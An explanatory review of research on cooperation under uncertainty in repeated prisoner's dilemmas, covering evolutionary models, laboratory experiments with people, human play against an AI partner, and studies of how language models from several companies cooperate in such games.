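In laboratory games, many people give up money to help an anonymous stranger they will never meet again. *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) proposes that uncertainty can explain this long-standing puzzle, because people can't always tell a single meeting from the start of a long relationship. Defecting on someone they will never see again gains them a little, but defecting on someone who would have become a regular partner may lose them years of cooperation. When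 they can't tell which they are facing, it makes sense to risk helping a stranger they won't meet again rather than risk losing a regular partner.

Delton and Krasnow (2014) illustrate this with a traveller at an airport who refuses to share a cab with a stranger. The stranger turns out to chair a department, and the traveller loses a job because of the refusal.

The simulation had 500 agents, paired at random in each of 10,000 generations. In the runs described here, half the pairs met once and half met repeatedly. Cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. Each agent saw a cue, a number that tended to be higher in repeated meetings, and correctly inferred from it which kind of meeting was more likely. Agents that chose to cooperate played tit-for-tat, and the others always defected. At first, agents almost never cooperated when they believed they would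 meet their partner only once, but mutation and selection could change how often they did.

| Chance that a "single" meeting is really repeated | Average length of repeated meetings | Cooperation evolved after judging the meeting single |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

In other simulations, agents always acted on their belief, but the amount of evidence they needed to form it could evolve. With the same modest benefits, they evolved to cooperate in about 60% of meetings that happened only once and to defect in only 1% of those that were repeated. The results also held when agents sometimes defected by accident and used grim trigger instead of tit-for-tat.

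A short calculation shows why. Suppose the partner is certain to play tit-for-tat and a repeated meeting lasts n rounds. Cooperation earns 2 a round, or 2n in total, while defection earns 3 in the first round and nothing after that. In a single meeting, cooperation costs 1. If p is the chance that the meeting is repeated, cooperating is better when

p(2n − 3) > 1 − p, or p > 1/(2n − 2).

The threshold is 12.5% for five rounds and 5.6% for ten. All three cases in the table are above it, though the one with 47% cooperation is only slightly above. Delton and colleagues correctly stress that the chance of meeting again is never zero while both people are alive, but a chance above zero isn't enough. At one in a million, the relationship would have to last about 500,000 rounds to justify the risk.

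Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, argued that the agents behave exactly as an unbiased rational player would. The calculation supports this. An agent who "believes" that a meeting is one-off thinks only that this is more likely than not, and it is sensible to cooperate given a 16% chance of a long relationship. So the simulation gives no reason to think that evolution built a special bias into human judgement, though it still explains why a sensible player might be generous to strangers.

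Their more serious objection is that agents in the model commit themselves for the whole relationship before it starts. Zimmermann and Efferson found that generosity doesn't reliably evolve if agents can adjust as they learn more about how long the relationship will last. In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-shot Cooperation*, Zefferman rebuilt the model with help from Delton and Krasnow and found the same result if agents can use forms of reciprocity besides tit-for-tat.

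*Why humans might help strangers*, a review of the wider debate, likewise traces the original result to tit-for-tat's unforgiving nature. An agent who defects in every round loses the whole relationship, but real people can hold back at first and become friendly later. If partners overlook one defection, a player who defects in the first round and then cooperates earns 3 instead of 2 in that round and loses nothing afterwards. Defecting first then does better than cooperating first in both one-off and repeated meetings.

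Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) replied to critics that people are also unsure which move is the last, so selection should generally favour generosity wherever cooperation brings gains. In *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, Krasnow and Delton (2016) added that generosity failed to evolve under largely the same conditions in which cooperation failed even in repeated meetings. This suggests that doubt about meeting again is a reason to be generous if reciprocity is already beneficial and a bad start is hard to repair. If partners forgive easily, the same doubt may be a reason to wait and see.

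### Learning who the other player is

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues designed the Bayesian Reciprocator, a program that cooperates by reducing its uncertainty about whether the other player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. It multiplies the other player's payoff by the probability that they are, then adds the result to its own payoff. If helping lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5, it helps as long as that probability is above 20%. The probability starts at 50% and rises or falls with each move the program sees. The program also considers what the other player could have known. A player who refuses to help someone who has just refused to help them may be selfish or reciprocating, so this lowers the probability less than an unprovoked refusal would.

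Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated populations of ten, where copies of successful players gradually replace others. With an error rate of 2.5%, selfish players were the most common type when pairs interacted only once or twice, and the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common when they interacted three or more times. When pairs interacted nine times, it remained the most common until the error rate reached about 30%.

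It can also learn by watching other players interact, which allows cooperation between players who meet only once. In that setting it coped when more than 20% of actions were mistakes, but selfish players took over when observers misread 7.5% of what they saw. Observers who misread different things form different opinions of the same player, while each assumes the others agree.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the program competed with strategies including always defect, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and extortion. It was the most common strategy under nearly all the conditions tested, including some in which always defect would have led without it. Always defect did better when games were very short or errors were very frequent.

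The program's starting beliefs covered exactly the types of player in the competition, so it never met a type it hadn't considered. A player among strangers would lack this advantage. The program also succeeded because it resolved doubt quickly. When errors are more frequent, it learns more slowly and needs longer games to sustain cooperation.

### Not knowing the state of the game

Not knowing the stakes sometimes helps players cooperate. Suppose the temptation payoff T is 4 or 6 with equal probability in each round, and the other payoffs are always 3, 1 and 0. Two grim-trigger players have δ = 0.55, so a player who defects loses an expected 2 × 0.55/0.45, or about 2.4 points, in later rounds. If they can't see T before they move, defecting gains 2 on average, less than the later loss, so they cooperate in every round. If they can see it, defecting when T is 6 gains 3, more than the later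 loss, so they can sustain cooperation only when T is 4.

In *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2023), Maria Kleshnina and colleagues studied evolving populations in which players' moves change the state of the game, as when overfishing depletes a lake. They compared players who know the current state with players who don't. In some games, cooperation was most common when nobody knew the state, but in others it could evolve only if players had precise information about the state.

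## Do people cooperate more or less under uncertainty?

The answer depends on what people are unsure about. In laboratory experiments, people cooperate more when they don't know which round will be the last. When cooperation would benefit them, they tend to cooperate less if they don't know how the other player will respond. Rare mistakes make people more forgiving and hardly change how often they cooperate, but frequent mistakes make them cooperate less.

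In a typical experiment, students play anonymously on computers for small sums of money. The computer ends each game at random, and everyone knows δ. When a game ends, the players get new partners and start another. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the random ending in 1978.

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found that people cooperated more in games that ended at random than in games of a fixed, known length with the same expected number of rounds. They also cooperated about four times as often when there was a 75% chance of another round (δ = 0.75) as in a single-round game. A random ending removes the known last round, where backward induction starts.

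### Why a cooperative equilibrium isn't enough

Many people defect even when cooperation could be an equilibrium. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave 266 New York University students a lot of practice by having each play between 23 and 77 games. A player got 50 points for defecting on a cooperator, 25 for mutual defection and 12 for cooperating with a defector. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48 points, and the chance of another round (δ) was 0.5 or 0.75. Each student faced only one combination of reward and δ.

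*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) later used the same data to estimate how many students were playing each strategy near the end of their session. The last column below gives the paper's estimates for always defect. The two columns before it give the equilibrium threshold and δ*, the stricter threshold that allows for strategic uncertainty.

| Reward R | δ in the experiment | Equilibrium threshold | δ* | Estimated share who always defected |
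|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 91% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 76% |
| 48 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 49% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 66% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 11% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0% |

When no cooperative equilibrium existed, cooperation fell with practice to the low levels seen in single-round games. In the two cases where δ was above the equilibrium threshold but below δ*, most students still always defected. Above δ*, cooperation rose with practice on average, but it fell in several sessions. Dal Bó and Fréchette concluded that having δ above both thresholds is not enough for high cooperation.

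Most students' choices made sense given what the others were doing, even when they chose to defect. With a reward of 40 and δ = 0.5, grim trigger earns 5 points more than always defect against another grim-trigger player and 13 points less against a defector. A student would need to be at least 72% sure of meeting a conditional cooperator to prefer grim trigger, and only about a quarter of the others used anything other than always defect. At δ = 0.75, the required confidence drops to 27%, and nearly nine in ten students used something other than always defect.

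*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveys this research and pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. It fits equations that estimate how often people cooperate in the first round of a game, given the payoffs, δ and the number of games already played. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the equations give these rates.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.9 |
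|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 44% | 51% | 53% | 58% |
| Seventh game | 24% | 43% | 48% | 63% |
| Fifteenth game | 14% | 43% | 51% | 75% |

In their first game, people who know the rules but have never seen anyone play hardly respond to δ. Nearly half cooperate at δ = 0.1, where defection is best whatever the other player does. By the fifteenth game, cooperation has become much rarer at values of δ where players can't gain from it and more common where they can. The estimates for the fifteenth game are less certain because they use fewer than half of the participants.

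This also explains why the earliest experiments found little effect. Roth and Murnighan reported that opening cooperation rose only from 19% to 36% as δ went from 0.105 to 0.895, but their participants played just one game at each value. If they had behaved like the people in the survey, the 17-percentage-point gap would have grown to about 61 points after fifteen games.

Inexperience therefore seems to weaken people's response to incentives, and this can raise or lower cooperation. But practice may teach people both how others play and how the game works, and experiments with human pairs can't easily separate the two.

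### How people respond to mistakes

Fudenberg and colleagues also ran their own experiment on noise, with 384 participants at Harvard. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, so the ratio of benefit to cost was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. δ was 7/8, so games lasted eight rounds on average. In the main version, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Players knew the error rate and found out when the computer had reversed their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

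The table shows how often people cooperated in their last four games and how many points per game each strategy would have earned against the estimated mix of players. The last column covers only cooperative strategies that people used.

| Benefit ÷ cost | Cooperation, all rounds | Estimated share who always defected | Points from always defect | Points from the best cooperative strategy in use |
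|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% | 29% | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 49% | 17% | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| 2.5 | 61% | 14% | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 59% | 23% | 21.0 | 29.7 |

At a ratio of 1.5, always defecting was the only equilibrium, the most common strategy and the most profitable one. At a ratio of 2, people who always defected earned about as much as the average participant, and at the two higher ratios they earned clearly less.

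The strategies that did best at the three higher ratios were lenient, meaning that they waited for more than one defection before punishing. They included tit-for-two-tats and a patient form of grim trigger that stops cooperating for good only after two rounds in a row with a defection. At those ratios, people went on cooperating 63% to 67% of the time after a partner's first defection. Once they had started punishing, they were slower to forgive, and returned to cooperation in only 18% to 33% of the rounds where they could have.

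A short calculation shows why leniency makes sense. Suppose 23% of players always mean to defect, the rest mean to cooperate as long as things go well, and each move has a 1/8 chance of being a mistake. A partner cooperates in round one and defects in round two. A would-be cooperator does this with probability 7/8 × 1/8, by making a mistake in round two. A defector does it with the same probability, by making a mistake in round one. The sequence is therefore no evidence either way, and the chance that the partner means well is still 77%. If the partner instead cooperates for three rounds and then defects, that chance is over 99%.

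To see how noise itself changed behaviour, Fudenberg and colleagues ran the game with a ratio of 4 at two lower error rates.

| Error rate | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperated after partner's first defection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% |

The small difference in overall cooperation between no errors and an error rate of one in sixteen could easily be chance, but the fall at one in eight is too large for that. Many participants said they had overlooked a first defection because they assumed it was an error. Doubt about the partner's intentions therefore made them more tolerant, but it did not make them cooperate more overall than people who faced no errors.

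Forgiving strategies can also be exploited. At the three higher ratios, strategies that defect first and then play leniently would have earned slightly more than any strategy people used, by about 5% at a ratio of 2 and 0.2% at a ratio of 4, but nobody seems to have found them. Nobody appeared to use win-stay lose-shift either, although it was an equilibrium at a ratio of 4 and does well in many evolutionary models. Fudenberg and colleagues had suspected that people would find it odd to cooperate right after both players had defected, as that strategy requires.

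Nearly a quarter of people always defected at a ratio of 4, which is also puzzling because it cost them about 30% of what they could have earned. Some of them hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more. Kindness doesn't seem to explain who was lenient. After the games, participants could share money with a stranger who couldn't respond, and those who gave more were no more likely to overlook a defection.

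### A partner whose plan is known

Experimenters can find out how much of this behaviour comes from strategic uncertainty by removing that uncertainty. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play against a computer that used grim trigger. They told participants exactly how the strategy worked, required them to pass a quiz before starting, and in every round showed them the computer's next move before they chose their own.

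Mutual cooperation earned each player 75 points and mutual defection 30, while defecting on a cooperator earned 120 and cooperating with a defector 15. With these payoffs, a player should cooperate throughout if δ is above 0.5 and defect throughout if it is below. The players were a group of 100 students and a group of 149 online workers, and each person played 24 games with δ between 0.1 and 0.7. The table shows how often they cooperated in the first round, alongside the rates that the equations in the published version of Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey (2018) imply for human pairs.

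| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Students against the computer | 10% | 76% |
| Online workers against the computer | 26% | 74% |
| Human pairs, inexperienced (estimate) | 46% | 56% |
| Human pairs, after 25 games (estimate) | 16% | 63% |

Students who knew their opponent's plan cooperated more than even experienced human pairs when δ made cooperation worthwhile, and less when it didn't. This suggests that strategic uncertainty lowers cooperation when cooperation is worthwhile and raises it a little when it isn't. The evidence is indirect, because Duffy and colleagues didn't run human pairs of their own. Replacing a person with a computer also removes any wish to be kind or fair to the other player, which may partly explain the lower cooperation at δ = 0.1.

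Even when people knew exactly how the opponent would play, they made many mistakes. Only two of the 100 students and one of the 149 online workers made the best choice in every round. At δ = 0.7, about a quarter of people in both groups opened with defection, which lowered their expected total from 250 points to 190. At δ = 0.4, more than half opened with cooperation. That error lost them fewer points, since cooperating throughout is worth 125 points there and defecting throughout is worth 140.

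More than half the people in each group cooperated at least once after they had already defected in the same game. This was a mistake, because the computer was certain to defect from then on. It became less common with practice but never disappeared. Another mistake, cooperating for a few rounds and then defecting, became more common. People who did this were apparently trying to guess the last round, but the chance of another round never changed, so waiting gave them no better idea of when the game would end.

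A third group of 101 students played longer games in person, with values of δ up to 0.85. They behaved much like the earlier groups. Three played perfectly, about three-fifths cooperated at least once after defecting, and many still tried to guess the last round.

These mistakes are hard to identify in ordinary human pairs. Someone who defects after several rounds of mutual cooperation may expect the partner to defect next, and someone who cooperates after defecting may be trying to make peace. Neither explanation works against a known grim-trigger player, who never defects first and never cooperates again after the other player defects. Some defections that look like mistrust between people may therefore come from a bad guess about when the game will end.

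Duffy and colleagues also gave participants a short test with questions whose obvious answers are wrong. People with higher scores responded more to δ. Among those with lower scores, cooperation was more closely related to how patient they said they were in everyday life, although that link was weak for the online workers. The right choice in this game is the same for anyone who wants more points, whatever their temperament, so cooperation rates in such experiments partly reflect how people understand the game and don't directly measure which choice earns the most points.

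### Playing with an AI partner

People also have to guess how an AI partner will play. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, studied this with 234 participants in Britain, most of whom played against OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and δ was 0.8, above both the equilibrium threshold of 0.35 and δ* at 0.65. Each participant played seven games and knew whether the partner was an AI or a person.

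| Partner and communication | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 45% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 69% |

After one conversation before the game, hardly any people always defected, compared with an estimated 40% without chat. The AI opened with cooperation in about 90% of games or more in every condition, so the difference in opening moves came almost entirely from the people. The conversation left the payoffs unchanged but gave people a reason to expect cooperation, which fits the idea that strategic uncertainty had kept them from cooperating. Even without chat, mutual cooperation rose with experience, from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three.

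The experiment's design calls for caution about the size of these effects. The games with an AI and chat took place in Lancaster, while the games with an AI but no chat and the games between people took place in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos recruited similar students at both universities and don't expect the location to matter, but both main comparisons depend on that assumption. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round, but only 40 seconds with another person. All the human pairs could chat, so the experiment can't show whether people trust an AI less than they trust each other when they can't chat.

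People played differently against a person than against an AI, even when they could chat with both. Against another person, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which an estimated 40% used. Against the AI, tit-for-tat disappeared and an estimated 40% cooperated whatever their partner did, compared with 15% against a person. These estimates are rough because cooperation was so common that few players had a defection to respond to. People nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. When cooperation with the AI broke down, the human almost always defected first.

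Other experiments have found that people cooperate less with machines than with each other. Anwar and Georgalos describe 2021 work by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, but still cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Fear that the machine would defect therefore doesn't explain why those participants cooperated less.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, found a similar effect with 1,152 participants and AI agents based on language models. Players exchanged messages before choosing and got a new partner in every round. People cooperated less with agents designed to be helpful, which almost always cooperated, than with other people. They cooperated about as much with "fair" agents as with people, although these agents slightly favoured their own interests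 and sometimes broke their promises. Participants who had met the helpful agents disagreed about whether other people would return the agents' cooperation or take advantage of it.

A reliably cooperative partner removes most of the risk of cooperating, but also much of the risk of defecting. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, nobody could retaliate in a later round, so defecting always earned more and cooperation depended on people's own norms. In Anwar and Georgalos's games, the partner stayed the same, and GPT-5.2 punished defection for longer than people did. The difference in retaliation may explain why people exploited cooperative machines in the first experiment and cooperated with them in the second, though the experiments also used different agents and instructions.

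## How do AI systems play repeated dilemmas?

Language models differ widely in how often they cooperate in repeated dilemmas, and more capable models don't reliably cooperate more. Some recent models respond sensibly to the payoffs, while others defect in games where cooperating would have earned them twice as much. Programs that learn by trial and error can also start cooperating, and when they do so while setting prices for rival sellers, customers pay higher prices.

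In a typical experiment with a language model, researchers describe the payoffs in words, list the moves so far and ask the model for its next move. They then add the result to the text, which is the model's only record of the game, and ask again.

### Ten rounds with a known end

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-4 and four other models, all released by 2023. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated that number. Mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points, and mutual defection earned each 5. If only one player defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing.

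Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds, although backward induction leads to defection from the start. But against a program that defected only in round one, GPT-4 cooperated in round one and defected in the other nine. The program never retaliated, so GPT-4 scored 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have scored by cooperating throughout. GPT-4 began cooperating again when the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes.

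*Playing repeated games with large language models* also reports that GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round, or when the researchers varied the chance of another round. Its cooperation with a copy of itself therefore probably didn't come from considering future rounds. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three other models of that period rarely defected first.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, the newest from early 2026. The prompt again gave the game's length as ten rounds and used neutral letters such as J and F for the two moves. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The table shows three very different models. The last four columns pool the prisoner's dilemma with related games.

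| Model | Overall | Round 1 | Round 10 | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | At least 99% | 57% | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 87% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Under 3% | Under 3% | 2% | 1% |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player facing tit-for-tat for ten rounds earns 30 points by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting. The best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32. Gemini 3 Pro came closest to that plan. Claude Opus 4.6 missed out on 2 points whenever both players cooperated in the last round, and GPT-5 Nano's habit of defecting would have earned it 18 points less than the best plan.

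Affonso compares Gemini's play to the reputation-building in Kreps and colleagues' model, where an ordinary player imitates tit-for-tat until near the end. A simpler explanation may be enough. Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed programs, and a player who recognised tit-for-tat would cooperate for nine rounds and then defect, without needing to deceive anyone. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but accepts that Claude may just not apply backward induction.

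One model, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated more often after its partner defected (22% of rounds) than after its partner cooperated (14%). Defecting could therefore earn a partner more in the current round and make the model more likely to cooperate in the next.

### When the end is uncertain

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance of the game ending. They ran seven evolutionary tournaments with the usual payoffs, in which language models from OpenAI and Google played against ten fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament began with 24 players and had five phases. After each phase, strategies with high average scores gained copies and those with low scores lost them. The prompt included the payoffs, the history, the chance that the game would end after each round, and an instruction to maximise total score.

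The chance that a match ended after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. No cooperative equilibrium exists when δ is 0.25. Google's models, the latest being Gemini 2.5 Flash, exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models, the latest being GPT-4o mini, remained highly cooperative, which hurt them in tournaments with hostile opponents. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals. A final tournament added Claude 3 Haiku, which was the most willing to restore cooperation after a defection and still did better than OpenAI's model head to head.

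The models also had to explain each move, and they often mentioned the chance of the game ending. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that the models reasoned about it. The reasoning wasn't always good. In one match with δ at 0.75, Gemini decided to defect because the game might end soon and its opponent seemed likely to defect anyway. The opponent was a generous tit-for-tat player that forgave one defection in ten. By cooperating, Gemini would have lost at most 2 points in that round and raised its expected return in the next. Each tournament ran only once, so luck may have decided which models spread.

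Other researchers have found that language models barely respond to δ. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models at δ = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and found about as much cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma at each value. They note that Pal and colleagues found the same. Anwar and Georgalos describe work in which models mostly cooperated regardless of the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating.

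The result from *CoopEval* isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, because all three values of δ it tested were above both thresholds for cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the equilibrium threshold was 0.5, and δ*, the stricter threshold that allows for strategic uncertainty, was about 0.67. A model that cooperated at 0.7 therefore had no reason to change at 0.9. A better test would use values of δ on both sides of the thresholds, as experiments with people do.

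Changing partners is another way to test this, because a player who won't meet the same partner again has less to gain by cooperating. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared people with models from five families, both when partners stayed the same and when they were shuffled.

| | Fixed partner | Shuffled partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 28.5% |
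| Qwen | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma | 93% | 88% |
| Phi | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated half as often when partners changed. Among the models, Gemma's cooperation fell the most, though only slightly, and Phi's rose. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* likewise found that its models didn't distinguish one-off meetings from repeated meetings with the same neighbours, though repeated meetings can support cooperation.

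The models in *CoopEval* did respond. Its main experiments used δ = 0.8 and covered four dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. With a fixed partner, the models averaged 0.59. With a new partner each round, they averaged 0.32 if they could see that partner's recent moves, and 0.23 if they could also see how its earlier partners had behaved. The extra information seems to have lowered their scores, even though it should have helped them tell justified defections from unprovoked ones.

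### Errors and selection

Few studies of current models include mistakes. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write complete strategies in words and then turn them into programs. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three prompt styles, making twelve sets of 75 strategies.

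The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar then simulated evolving populations of twelve players. Each player was aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and drew a strategy of that kind for every match. Each run continued until only one kind remained. In half of the set-ups, every move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive players, averaged here over the twelve sets. The second column shows what that share would be if payoffs made no difference.

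| Starting population | By chance alone | No errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 67% | 42% | 65% |

Aggressive strategies did much worse than chance without errors, even when they began as the majority, but almost as well as chance with errors. The shift towards aggression appeared in all twelve sets when the population started evenly divided. This fits the earlier findings on noise, including the fall in people's cooperation at a similar error rate.

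The models wrote aggressive strategies when asked to, so these results measure how well their strategies perform and are only weak evidence of how the models would choose to play. Each combination of model and prompt also had only one collection of strategies, so a new collection might give different figures.

Whether selection favours cooperation among language models also depends on the size of the group. Tewolde and colleagues calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model scored higher. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 in repeated games, but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in one-round games as the more generous models disappeared. But *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that when users imitated whatever had worked best for others, large groups drifted to selfish play and low payoffs in all three games studied. Its groups were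 much larger than those in Tewolde's study, and its agents were based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

Those three games were group dilemmas, such as sharing a common resource. With two players, one can punish the other by defecting, but in a group of hundreds, a player who stops contributing punishes everyone and barely affects the defector. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the three games.

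### Do more capable models cooperate more?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. The table shows how often each cooperated in 100 single-round games.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
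| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

In the public goods game, four players each choose whether to put their money into a common pot. The pot doubles and the players share it equally, so each player gets back only half of their own contribution, but everyone doubles their money if all contribute. GPT-4o's cooperation rate in this game fell from 96% to 33% when Li and Shirado had it reason through fifteen steps before choosing.

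Defection is dominant in a single round, so these figures don't show reasoning models making a mistake. If anything, they played better by the standard of their own payoffs. The repeated version is more relevant. Groups of four played ten rounds of the public goods game, and the models were told only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but each additional o1 lowered the group's total.

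Here the reasoning models did lose by defecting. Li and Shirado deliberately didn't tell the models that the game would repeat, partly because the training data might have presented cooperation as the approved answer in repeated games. If o1 took each round to be the last, it would have defected for the same reason as in a single game. The experiment doesn't show how o1 would have played if it had been told that it would meet the same group again.

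Tewolde and colleagues told each model they tested to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), the small open model Qwen3-30B and, for comparison, GPT-4o from 2024. In a single round, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, including the two that didn't reason. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

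When the game was repeated, GPT-4o had the lowest average score. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, and it did slightly better without reasoning (0.65) than with it (0.63). The newer models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs. They cooperated because repetition made it worthwhile, and they cooperated less than GPT-4o when cooperation didn't benefit them.

This supports a modest version of the prediction, that more capable models are better at identifying when cooperation is beneficial. The stronger version, that they cooperate more in general, fits poorly with Affonso's comparison of successive models. As both companies' models became more capable, OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, falling from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, rising from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5%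 for 2.5 Flash and 57% for 3 Flash.

Affonso also found that larger models from the same company cooperated more. Anthropic's Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, and its larger Sonnet and Opus models about 70%. But the larger models played only against fixed programs, once for each pairing, while the smaller models also played against each other. A conditional cooperator defects more when it meets more defectors, so the difference in opponents may explain some of this gap. The comparisons between generations of small models don't have this problem.

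All 25 models scored similarly in games of coordination and competition, such as auctions. They differed mainly in cooperation and trust, and which company trained a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Training choices, which Affonso couldn't observe directly, are the most likely explanation.

### Famous games and imaginary points

A model's training data almost certainly includes the prisoner's dilemma, Axelrod's tournaments and the advice people drew from them. The model may therefore repeat that advice about cooperation instead of working out which strategy scores best. Naming the moves with neutral letters reduces this problem only slightly, because the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are also familiar.

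The models Tewolde and colleagues tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers suspect this may be because the game is simple or appears often in the training data. In the repeated public goods game and the less familiar traveller's dilemma, where each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round. A model that understood why repetition supports cooperation should have been able to apply that reasoning in these games too.

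Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that the models had little to memorise, since the length of each game was uncertain and no published tournament had included these language models. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, found that models adapted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy mid-game. Both points are evidence against simple recitation, but a model could still have learned a general recipe, such as cooperating first and retaliating against defection, and be adjusting it to what it sees.

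The wording of the prompt also affects how models play. One of Zúñiga Bolívar's three prompt styles described the game as an everyday situation, such as a trade negotiation, without game theory terms. In populations without errors, this raised the share of aggressive takeovers for all four models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 2% to 24% when the population started evenly divided, and from 24% to 65% when most players started aggressive. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that the size of the stakes and the language of the prompt also affect cooperation. Multiplying every payoff by ten shouldn't affect a player who only wants more points, since each threshold for δ stays the same.

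The payoffs are also only numbers in a text. A student in a laboratory keeps the money, but a language model neither gains nor loses anything by its score. If a prompt tells the model to maximise its points, its play shows how well it follows that instruction. If the prompt gives no goal, the model has to infer what the researchers want, and it may cooperate because that seems like a good answer. Neither kind of experiment shows how a model would play in pursuit of a goal it actually had.

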